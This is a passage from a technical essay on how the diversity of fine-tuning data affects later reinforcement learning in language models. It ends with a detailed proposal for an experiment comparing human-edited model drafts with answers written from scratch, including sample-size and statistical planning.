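If an assistant always uses the same method on math questions, that may matter to its developer if the assistant still has to go through RL, even though most users don't mind. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so if SFT has made a method very rare, the model may never try it and be rewarded for it.

### Learning from a group of attempts

As described earlier, DeepSeek's kind of RL makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and less likely if it is below. With a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a correct final result and 0 for a wrong one, the strength of the adjustment depends on

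$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from that problem.

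A group is mixed if it contains at least one success and one failure. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, give the probability of a mixed group. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, which leaves

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

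| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of groups of eight that are mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in this share. Suppose one model is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest, while another is right half the time on every problem. Both average 50%, but the first produces no mixed groups, so RL can't improve it, while 99% of the second model's groups are mixed.

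Groups in which every attempt fails are a bigger problem than groups in which every attempt succeeds, because the model can already solve the problems in the second kind. Narrow SFT data can create more of the failing groups. Suppose a model can solve a problem by listing cases but not by algebra. If it lists cases in 10% of its attempts, 57% of groups of eight will include at least one such attempt. If SFT on similar solutions has cut that share to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will.

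Larger groups help, but they take a lot of compute. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates the success rate below which all the attempts in most groups get the same result. It is 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of sixteen and 2.1% for groups of 32, so doubling the number of attempts only halves the threshold. A method with a success rate of 0.1% would need groups of about 700 to reach the threshold.

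Developers often use a reward model to score writing and advice on a scale, which makes exact ties less common. But eight nearly identical essays will get nearly identical scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation can turn noise in the scores into a strong training signal.

### Why pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked these quantities through SFT. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters on 30,000 math examples for ten epochs and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. In the larger model, the solutions to each problem became more alike in their final answers, arithmetic steps and meaning, until most of the probability was on a single solution.

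A little algebra shows how both can happen at once. If a model solves a problem with probability $\rho$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. For two attempts, the average over all problems is exactly

$$1 - \left[(1 - \bar\rho)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho)\right]$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average success rate and $\text{Var}(\rho)$ is its variance from one problem to another. (For more than two attempts, the same reasoning gives an upper limit instead of an exact value.) A model that solves every problem half the time has no variance, so its pass@2 is 75%. Suppose more SFT turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but the variance is now 0.24 and pass@2 falls from 75% to 60%. Dang and colleagues saw this pattern develop in the 2-billion-parameter model, whose success rates moved toward 0 and 1 as SFT went on.

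The effect was milder in a larger model. During fine-tuning on 114,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on a test of only 30 competition problems eventually rose more slowly but didn't fall.

### Whether RL can bring back a rare method

Dang and colleagues also studied a simplified setting in which a model chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one, and gets a reward of 1 for any good strategy. They proved that a model trained with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, or with a simplified version of the group-based method described above, eventually uses only one of the good strategies. Whichever strategy happens to succeed first becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and the rewards make it more likely still.

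Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from where it was when RL began. With this penalty, if REINFORCE settles on a final policy $p^*$, the good strategies keep the proportions they had in the starting policy $p_0$:

$$\frac{p^*(i)}{\sum_j p^*(j)} = \frac{p_0(i)}{\sum_j p_0(j)}$$

The sums cover only the good strategies, which all earn the same reward, so the balance between reward and penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

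For example, suppose a model starts RL using one correct method in 18% of its attempts, another in 2%, and a wrong method in the other 80%. If RL removes nearly all the wrong attempts, the two correct methods end up with about 90% and 10%. A model that started with 10% for each would end up with an even split. RL makes both models accurate, but each keeps the ratio between the two correct methods that it had after SFT.

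Real models don't choose from a fixed list of strategies, and what they learn on one problem can affect how they approach another. They can also gain variety during RL, as Olmo 3 Think did to a small extent. So the theorem is stronger evidence that RL has no built-in tendency to restore variety than that RL never restores it.

A developer can also improve the model that RL starts from. Dang and colleagues averaged the model's weights after the first pass through the SFT data with its weights at the end. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k, and its pass@1 was higher than before. RL reached higher accuracy with less data from the averaged model than from the final SFT model. Starting from the averaged model also beat starting from an early version chosen for its high pass@4. Because all of these models had learned from the same examples, the results show that the starting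 model matters, but not that narrow data makes it worse.

### Diverse and similar solutions from one pool

Olmo 3 couldn't show what happens when only the SFT data changes, but Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for RL.

They started with a large pool of model-written puzzle solutions that had passed an automatic check. A program split each solution into steps and labeled each step by type, such as calculation, checking, or trying another branch. It then summarized which steps appeared, in what order, and where the solution turned back. For the diverse set, the researchers grouped solutions with similar summaries and repeatedly picked the one least like those already chosen from its group. For the similar set, they took the solutions closest to the pool's average.

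In the main experiment, they fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, each on 50,000 solutions of one kind, taken from 64 types of puzzle. Both versions then went through the same RL on 384 types. On the 321 tested types that SFT had left out, pass@8 was 16.9 percentage points higher for the version trained on diverse solutions. That version solved 1,133 test questions that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. Given the reported overlap, it solved about 2,300 questions in total, compared with about 1,200 for the other. The advantage held even on puzzles harder than any in SFT or RL.

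A second experiment is closer to the question of edited drafts, because many annotation projects take all their drafts from one model. A single Qwen model wrote every solution in the pool. The researchers selected a set of diverse solutions and a set of similar ones at each of three sizes (10,000, 25,000 and 50,000) and again applied the same RL to each pair. Averaged over ten mathematics competitions, pass@8 was 3.4 to 6.2 points higher with the diverse sets. One model's solutions can therefore contain useful variety if someone selects for it. Selection also takes little compute, about three hours on ordinary processors for a pool of over two million solutions. But a project that collects one edited answer per prompt has no pool to select from unless it keeps several drafts.

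Some of the difference between the training sets remained after RL. When two smaller Qwen models were trained on diverse solutions, their correct puzzle answers varied 15–17% more in wording over the first 128 words, but only 4–6% more over the first 512. These models went straight from SFT to RL, so the results don't show what would happen with preference tuning in between, which removed much of the variety from Olmo 3 Instruct.

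### How much of this applies to edited drafts

The similar sets in these experiments were much narrower than an editing project would normally produce, because the researchers deliberately took them from the center of the pool. In one pair of puzzle datasets, solutions to the same prompt were on average 2.3 times as far apart in the diverse set as in the similar one. When Zhang and colleagues compared diverse selection with random selection and several other methods on public datasets, diverse selection did better every time, but the relative gain in average score was only 1.2% to 10.8%. If the alternative scored 50%, diverse selection would score between 50.6% and 55.4%.

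The two puzzle sets may have differed in more than how the solutions reasoned. The researchers selected from the whole pool without fixing how many solutions came from each puzzle type, so the similar set may have covered the types less evenly. The program also labeled steps partly by their wording. Each version had only one training run, so it is hard to tell how much of a given difference was luck.

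Not every result favored diverse data. Models trained on diverse selections from two public datasets scored 0.6 and 1.0 points lower on one test of instruction following. The model trained on diverse data solved 1.75% of the questions in one set of puzzles in four attempts, compared with 6% for the other model.

The evidence that mixed groups explain the benefit is weak. Before RL, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 64 math problems from another pair of models. The model trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 35 problems (54.7%) and the model trained on similar solutions on 30 (46.9%), although the first was slightly less accurate on average. The model before SFT had mixed results on 33, so SFT seems to have raised or lowered the number depending on the data, but differences this small could be chance.

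In the main puzzle experiment, the diverse version also had more mixed groups before RL and failed completely on fewer questions. So part of its final advantage already existed when RL began, and the researchers didn't test whether RL improved the diverse version more than the other one.

They also compared training on solutions from several models with training on the same number of solutions from one. After SFT on puzzles and RL on mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 65% of one set of math problems on the first attempt when twelve models had written its SFT data, and 34% when one had. The twelve included much larger models than the single writer, so the quality of their solutions may explain some of the difference. In another comparison, a smaller model scored higher on average with two writers (30.4%) than with five (21.5%), so adding writers doesn't reliably improve the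 data.

A project with a fixed number of training examples also has to choose between more problems and more solutions to each. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that, for a fixed number of examples, including different solutions to fewer problems gave an advantage that lasted through RL.

### Different steps or different wording

An editor can rewrite every sentence of a solution without changing its method. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied wording helps RL as much as varied steps. They turned solutions to school math problems into formulas, rewrote the formulas with rules such as $a(b+c) = ab + ac$, checked the results with a solver, and had a language model turn them back into prose. They compared SFT on these solutions with SFT on paraphrases of the originals, following both with the same RL. The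 table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Model | Paraphrases: after SFT → after RL | Different steps: after SFT → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.3 → 74.5 | 61.7 → 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.3 → 82.9 | 73.4 → 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 76.4 |

Paraphrases gave higher accuracy after SFT in all three models, but different steps gave higher accuracy after RL. If this holds more widely, a developer who judges edited data by accuracy after SFT could choose the wrong dataset.

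But the gains are small. The two Qwen models scored 76.9% and 83.0% after training on the original solutions, almost the same as after training on different steps. The method beat the best alternative by less than half a point in four of the six comparisons, which also included logic problems. For the smallest model, the paper reports two scores after RL, 76.95% and 75.06%, for what appears to be the same setup. This gap is larger than five of the six gains.

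Across the training methods, the variety of a model's reasoning after SFT had a rank correlation of 0.77 with its accuracy after RL. Each comparison included only four methods, so this is suggestive at best. More solutions per problem didn't always help. In a test on the smallest model, accuracy after RL peaked at five and was about two points lower at twenty.

### Too much training on any data

Several 2026 studies found that RL works less well after too much SFT, even when the examples don't change. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five versions, trained for between one and nearly six passes through the data. They repeated this three times and gave every version the same RL, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty in the main runs.

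| Passes through the SFT data | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The version with the best accuracy before RL had the worst results during and after it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The third column comes from quick tests with 20 samples per problem, and the last column comes from a more thorough test with 128. The gap between the first and last versions is 32 points in the quick tests but only about 4 in the thorough one. The most heavily trained version also scores higher in the thorough test after RL than its best quick-test score during RL, so the two tests can't be measuring exactly the same thing.

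Aphale and Liu blame groups in which every attempt fails. In one run, the most heavily trained version's pass@1 fell to 2% by step 200 of RL. At that rate, all eight attempts would have the same result in 85% of groups of eight. This could explain why the model didn't recover, but it less easily explains why it declined, because at its starting accuracy of 18.7% the same formula gives only 19%. That figure is probably too low, since the formula applies to a single problem, and differences in accuracy between problems make uniform groups more common than the average suggests.

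A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, was right 35–41% of the time before RL and showed no such reversal. All four of its versions finished RL with a pass@10 between 84% and 88%. Heavy SFT may therefore be a risk mainly for models that rarely succeed at the RL tasks.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested a more extreme case with a 4-billion-parameter model, comparing two passes through the data with 32. They also tried two remedies. One was DFT, a version of the SFT loss that weights each token by the probability the model gives it, to limit overconfidence. For the other, they averaged the 32-pass model's weights with the base model's, then reset the units that contributed most to overconfident predictions. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests.

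| Starting point for RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 passes | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| SFT, 32 passes | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| SFT with the DFT loss | 8.5% | 15.2% |
| SFT, 32 passes, then averaged and partly reset | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The repaired model scored lowest of the four before RL and highest after it. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0%, so it accounted for most of the improvement. Heavy SFT did less damage to a larger model that used tools to serve simulated customers. After RL, that model averaged 52.5% with heavy SFT and 53.8% with moderate SFT.

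Changing the SFT loss was less successful. DFT gave only a slightly better result than 32 passes of ordinary SFT. Label smoothing, which had improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, did much worse when Aphale and Liu tried it on their most heavily trained version. Pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but pass@10 never got above 21% during RL. Label smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, which makes a model less predictable without making it more likely to try another sensible method. The result comes from a single run at one setting, but it is a reason to test any loss meant to increase variety by running RL afterward.

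Narrow data and excessive training cause similar problems but need different fixes. A developer can stop SFT earlier or average weights without collecting new data, but neither teaches the model a method missing from the examples. The two problems may also reinforce each other. Training on fifty edits of similar drafts is close to training on one answer fifty times, so a model might become overconfident sooner on edited data. This is a guess, because neither of the overtraining studies varied the data.

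### When SFT widens exploration

SFT can also add methods that the base model rarely or never used. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three related models on 60 competition problems, with 640 attempts at each. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. DeepSeek made the second by fine-tuning the first on R1's solutions, and another developer made the third by training the second with RL.

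SFT raised pass@k well above the starting model's, and RL didn't raise it further. SFT also increased the number of plausible next tokens at each step, as it did in two other models that the researchers fine-tuned on a public dataset. Final answers became less varied after SFT and much less varied after RL. Some of that loss probably came from removing errors, but the starting model also solved some problems that the fine-tuned one couldn't.

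Liu and colleagues mention a similar finding by Matsutani and colleagues (2026), that SFT can give a model more correct paths to a solution. These results are compatible with the experiments on diverse and similar solutions. R1 was a much stronger reasoner than the Qwen model, so even a narrow selection of R1's solutions could have contained methods that were new to the Qwen model. For the same reason, edited drafts should help exploration most when they come from a stronger model. They probably help least when they come from an earlier version of the model being trained, as some of Meta's did, unless the editors add new methods.

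### DeepSeek-R1's edited starting data

None of these experiments compared human-edited answers with answers written from scratch. Nearly all the training solutions came from models, and a program could check the final results of most of the tasks. An editor might make such solutions less varied than a selection program would by removing false starts, or more varied by adding a method the model had missed.

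DeepSeek-R1 is a rare documented case in which people edited reasoning traces before RL. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, learned to reason through RL alone, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand of the conversational rewrites described earlier before running RL again.

The finished model was among the best reasoners of its time, so RL can succeed after SFT on data with an edited, fairly uniform style. The editing was meant to make the traces easier to read, and a rewrite can do that while keeping every check and change of approach. But if a rewrite removes a failed attempt, the training data loses an example of how to recover from it.

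R1's starting dataset also had only a few thousand examples, which leave much more of the base model's variety intact than the millions that Olmo 3 learned from. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published a version of R1 that started from the unedited traces, so R1's success doesn't show whether the editing made any problems harder for RL to learn to solve.

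## An experiment that would measure the harm

The missing experiment would train some assistants on edited model drafts and others on answers written from scratch to the same prompts, then compare them through the rest of their training. The design proposed here tests each step between editing and harm separately, so that if there were no harm, the results would also show which step failed to occur.

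### Who writes and who edits

The training prompts would be 3,000 requests from real users, divided evenly among factual questions, safety-related requests, creative tasks, contested questions and problems with checkable solutions. For each prompt, a program would pick nine annotators at random, assign six to write an answer from scratch and give each of the other three a draft to edit. Random assignment matters because some annotators write much better than others. In the translation study by Liu and colleagues at Google, the choice of writers mattered more than whether they wrote or edited.

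Each annotator would do both jobs, writing and editing, on different prompts. Schroeder and colleagues kept each of their 410 annotators in a single condition, which stops habits from carrying over but needs more people. Carry-over may be a small problem. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised a detector's measure of AI-written text in students' work by 22.2 percentage points. In a later session without AI, the difference between students who had had access and those who hadn't was 0.7 points, which could be chance. But a detector can miss borrowed ideas, so annotators should write and edit in separate blocks, in random order. Researchers could then check whether people write differently after editing.

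One current assistant would write all the drafts, but each editor would get a newly generated one. Three edits of the same draft would be more alike than the answers in an ordinary project, where each prompt usually has one draft and one editor. The researchers should also keep drafts that an editor approves unchanged or rewrites completely. *Beemo* and *HelpSteer3* left these out.

The main threat to the from-scratch answers is that annotators may secretly use a model. If a third of the answers come from a model, a true difference of 3 points might be measured as 2, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 2.25 times as many test prompts as detecting a 3-point one. Velutharambath and colleagues found that 60% of researchers with over five years of crowdsourcing experience had noticed model-written answers. The share was lower among newer researchers, who may be missing some. Supervised annotators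 using software that blocks pasting and records typing would be safer than anonymous crowdworkers.

Before any training, the researchers would check whether edited answers to a prompt are more alike than answers written from scratch. If they aren't, harm through sameness can't occur, and the researchers can skip the rest of the experiment. Recent studies disagree about whether using a model makes people's writing more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays by people who relied heavily on a model clustered together, while people who only consulted one wrote essays closer to unaided writing. The study of students found no such narrowing. Neither study tested editing full drafts, which may have a stronger effect. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people's writing moved closest to a model's suggestion when the suggestion was a complete answer instead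 of an outline.

### Five training sets

| Training set | Answers | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Three of the six from-scratch answers to each prompt, chosen at random | The baseline |
| Edited | The three edited drafts | Compared with from scratch: the whole effect of editing |
| Unedited | The same three drafts before editing | Compared with edited: what the editors add |
| Similar from-scratch | Three of the six from-scratch answers, chosen to be as alike as the edited ones | Compared with from scratch: the effect of sameness alone |
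| Edited, same cost | As many edited answers as the from-scratch budget would buy, with extra prompts | Compared with from scratch: the choice a developer faces |

The first four sets would have 9,000 examples each. Editing changes both the variety and the quality of the answers, and together these sets would separate the two.

The similar from-scratch set needs the most care. Its answers should be about as similar to each other as the edited answers are, whereas Zhang and colleagues made their similar set deliberately narrow. There are 20 ways to choose three answers from six, so a program can often find a group with about the right similarity. The set should also match the edited set in how often answers to different prompts share an opening or framing, because a stock opening repeated over thousands of prompts can change a model's behavior. Where even the most similar from-scratch answers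 are more varied than the edited ones, the set will understate the effect of sameness, so the researchers should report how close the match was.

At the pace recorded in *Fine-tuning with HED-IT*, the annotators would need about 1,300 hours for the first four sets. The same-cost set would be about 2.3 times as large as the from-scratch one and would add 300 hours. If editing costs 60% as much as writing, as the Google study assumes, the same-cost set would be 1.7 times as large. The researchers should time their own annotators instead of relying on either figure, since suggestions saved no time in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

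### Correctness and length

Edited answers will probably contain fewer errors than from-scratch ones, and they may be longer. The main comparison should include both differences, since a developer who switches to editing gets them along with less varied answers. To measure how much errors contribute, the researchers could have fact-checkers mark wrong answers without knowing how each was made, then correct those answers with as few changes as possible and train again. Deleting the wrong answers instead would leave the from-scratch set with fewer examples and easier prompts.

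Longer answers contain more tokens, so two sets of 9,000 answers can give a model very different amounts of training. Annotators in both groups should get the same target length for each prompt. A second comparison could use only the prompts where the edited and from-scratch answers differ in average length by less than 10%.

Adjusting the finished assistants' scores for length is no substitute. If editing makes an assistant wordy and that makes its answers worse, the adjustment would hide a real harm.

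The similar from-scratch set should match the baseline on correctness and length. Correct answers tend to resemble each other, so selecting only for similarity would also favor more accurate answers and make similarity look better than it is.

### Training the assistants

Every run would start from the Olmo 3 base model, because the data for its later training is public. Starting there would avoid the flaw in the existing Olmo 3 comparison, in which both lines had already gone through the same narrow SFT. Each SFT model would go through the same preference tuning and RL, and the researchers would test it after each stage.

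The amount of preference training after SFT has to be in proportion to the amount of SFT data. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about one preference pair for every eleven SFT examples, so 9,000 SFT examples would need about 800 pairs. Training on all 200,000 of Olmo's pairs could hide any difference between the SFT sets. A few extra runs with all of the pairs would show whether a difference remains after more preference training.

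RL would take most of the computing budget. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model with either SFT or DPO took about six hours on one graphics processor. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a form of RL used twelve times as much processor time as SFT.

### One outcome for each kind of task

After each stage, the assistants would give 16 answers to every test prompt at the temperature that ordinary users get.

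| Task | Main outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Accuracy, and the share of questions with the same wrong answer in all 16 samples | An answer key |
| Safety | Share of requests that get the right decision in every sample | Harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious, labeled by two judges |
| Calibration | How well signs of doubt pick out wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Disagreement, stated confidence and token probability, scored separately |
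| Creative work | Number of functionally different answers of equal quality | Readers who don't know the source rate quality; judges count the differences among answers above a fixed rating |
| Contested questions | Share of the reasonable views that one answer presents fairly | A list of views made in advance; people who hold each view judge its presentation |
| RL | Pass@8 after RL, and accuracy gained per 100 training steps | Problems with checkable solutions, with the same number of samples at every test |

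For creative work, the judges could be language models given a definition of what counts as different, like the judges Jain and colleagues validated. People could check a sample of the verdicts. For contested questions, the main outcome is what a single answer contains, because most people ask only once.

A measure that can't detect narrowing would make edited drafts look harmless. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked his safety tests before relying on them. He compared two sets of answers from the same model, and the tests correctly showed no difference. Then he trained models on medical advice with a rising share of harmful answers to see how large a change the tests could detect. A similar check here would train models on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the answers are near-copies of one another. If the creative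 measure can't distinguish the 0% model from the 100% model, it won't detect the milder effect of editing.

Kaplan also found that a single overall score would have missed changes confined to a few kinds of behavior, so the researchers should score the six outcomes separately. In one reasoning model, harmful training hardly affected the answers until he turned the reasoning off. If an assistant can reason before answering, the researchers should therefore test it with reasoning on and off.

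### How many test prompts

Suppose an assistant trained on from-scratch answers gets 50% of factual questions right. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each assistant answers its own set of questions once, the number of questions for each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The constants $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$, which set the false-alarm risk and the chance of detection, are 1.96 and 0.84. With accuracies of 50% and 53%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.499 / 0.0009$, or about 4,400 independent prompts per arm. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many. (The software described in *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation.)

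Giving both assistants the same prompts reduces the noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces it further, since less depends on the luck of one draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

$\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the assistants' chances of success varies from prompt to prompt. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each assistant's score varies between answers to the same prompt, and $K$ is the number of answers per prompt. In one of Miller's examples, each assistant's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two assistants' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then $\omega^2$ is 1/12, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each 1/6. Miller's paper gives 1/9 for $\omega^2$,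 apparently by mistake. The table applies the corrected values to a 3-point difference.

| | One answer per prompt | Sixteen answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each arm | 4,400 per arm | 1,600 per arm |
| Same prompts for both arms | 3,600 in total | 900 in total |

Pairing cuts the total number of prompts from 8,800 to 3,600, even with one answer each. Collecting more answers per prompt cuts that number by another 75%, and the experiment needs those answers anyway to measure variety.

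Pairing and averaging have similar benefits on real tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing or averaging, but by only 2 to 4 points with both. Pairing helps most when the models are very alike. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found that testing a compressed model and its original on the same items typically required about a quarter as many items as treating the two as separate samples. Assistants trained on different answers will probably agree with each other less than a compressed model agrees with its original.

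Lowering the temperature to reduce noise would remove the variety that the experiment is meant to measure, and it can even make scores noisier. Miller shows that on a true-or-false test where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a temperature of 0 triples the variance between questions.

The prompts also have to be independent. Ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated questions, and Miller found that allowing for such groups can triple the margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual error bars are far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. A panel of experts might produce only 100 good contested questions, so measuring that outcome may require a different statistical method or a larger panel.

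### How many training runs

Using more test prompts measures the difference between two assistants more precisely, but another pair trained the same way might differ by more or less. This is because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called a seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method they had measured. Formatting probably caused some of it, since the weakest model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The average length of the models' reasoning varied much less, so measures of variety may need fewer runs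 than accuracy does.

Other studies found much smaller differences. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), standard deviations over three runs were about 0.2 to 0.8 points on tests of general knowledge, school math and programming. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports 0.6 points for both SFT and DPO in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 2.0 for DPO in a 3-billion-parameter model, based on only two runs. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), DPO gave steadier results than SFT. The researchers suggest RL adds variation because the model learns from its own random samples.

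If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the number needed in each arm is roughly

$$R = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The table shows the result for an 80% chance of detecting 3 points, leaving aside noise from the prompts.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 1 |
| 1 point | 2 |
| 2 points | 7 |
| 4.4 points (the Greek study) | 34 |

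The noise from training runs and the noise from test prompts add up. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the standard error of that difference can be at most 1.07 points. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the runs alone contribute 1.26 points, so no number of prompts would be enough. With a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs per arm and about 1,200 shared prompts would be enough. A reasonable plan is therefore five runs for each of the five training sets and 2,000 test prompts for each kind of task, which leaves some prompts to spare. This plan requires 25 models, each going through three stages.

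A pilot should measure the variation between runs before anyone commits to those numbers, though a few runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the Greek study's 4.4 points is 2.3 to 27.7. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six runs of a speech model and calculated that a study would need from 1 to 94 runs, depending on the measure and the size of the effect. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a guide that takes less compute, the variation between the last few saved versions of a single run. But that could miss a failure like the one in the Greek study, where one whole run went badly.

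The calibration outcome may need fewer runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), a score for how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones had a standard deviation of about 0.009 between runs. If Olmo 3 is similar, four runs per arm would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02.

The researchers should follow each model through all three stages and compare its scores from one stage to the next. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this with five seeds and found that DPO raised one score by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. The same comparison would show how much later training narrows the gap between edited and from-scratch answers.

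### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

The researchers should publish their rules for judging the results before they see any. Otherwise they could call a 2-point loss negligible or serious depending on what they hoped to find. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference could still count as equivalent. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

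For facts and safety, developers want answers to converge, so less variety wouldn't count against edited drafts. Edited drafts would only have to be non-inferior, meaning that any loss in accuracy or good decisions is smaller than a margin set beforehand. If there is no true difference, ruling out a 3-point loss takes as many prompts as detecting a 3-point loss. If edited drafts are actually 1 point worse, ruling out a 3-point loss takes 2.25 times as many.

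Three points is a reasonable margin for accuracy, coverage of views and pass@8. The proposed margins are 0.02 for calibration and, for creative work, a tenth of the baseline's number of different answers. Compliance with harmful requests needs a tighter margin, perhaps 1 point, because each failure can be serious. If assistants comply with about 2% of such requests, ruling out a 1-point rise takes about 3,100 requests per arm, with one answer each. These margins are value judgments, and a hospital might reasonably want smaller ones.

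The same rules can apply to every outcome. This table uses the 3-point margin. Negative numbers mean that edited drafts did worse than from-scratch answers.

| Example of a 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −7 to −4 | Harm |
| −5 to −1 | Harm, possibly small |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | A loss too small to matter |
| −2 to +1 | No harm that matters |
| +1 to +4 | Benefit |
| −5 to +2 | Inconclusive |

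*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) used a simpler version, with verdicts of equivalent, different or inconclusive. Its margin was about the same size as the gap between the best and worst of three runs, so one lucky run could have changed a verdict. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of preference tuning, is a good example of when to set the margin. It drew on two pilot runs, then fixed a margin of 5 points before training the six runs used for its results.

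Testing six outcomes at three stages makes 18 tests. If editing had no effect, about one of them would look significant by chance. The conclusion about each outcome should therefore be based on the finished assistant, with a correction for testing six outcomes. Under Holm's method, a common correction, the strongest result has to be significant at the 0.8% level instead of 5%. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect at that level requires about 50% more prompts and runs.

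The other training sets would help explain the result. If the edited set and the similar from-scratch set do equally badly, the lack of variety within each set is the likely cause, and more varied drafts should help. If only the edited set does badly, the cause is probably the drafts' content, such as errors that editors miss. If the similar set does worse than the baseline but the edited set does not, that would mean the edited set's better quality had made up for its lost variety.

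A gap that appears after SFT and disappears by the end of RL would matter only to developers who stop training early. If training on edited answers produces a worse model when the prompts are the same but a better one when the budget is the same, a developer should keep editing and spend the savings on new prompts.
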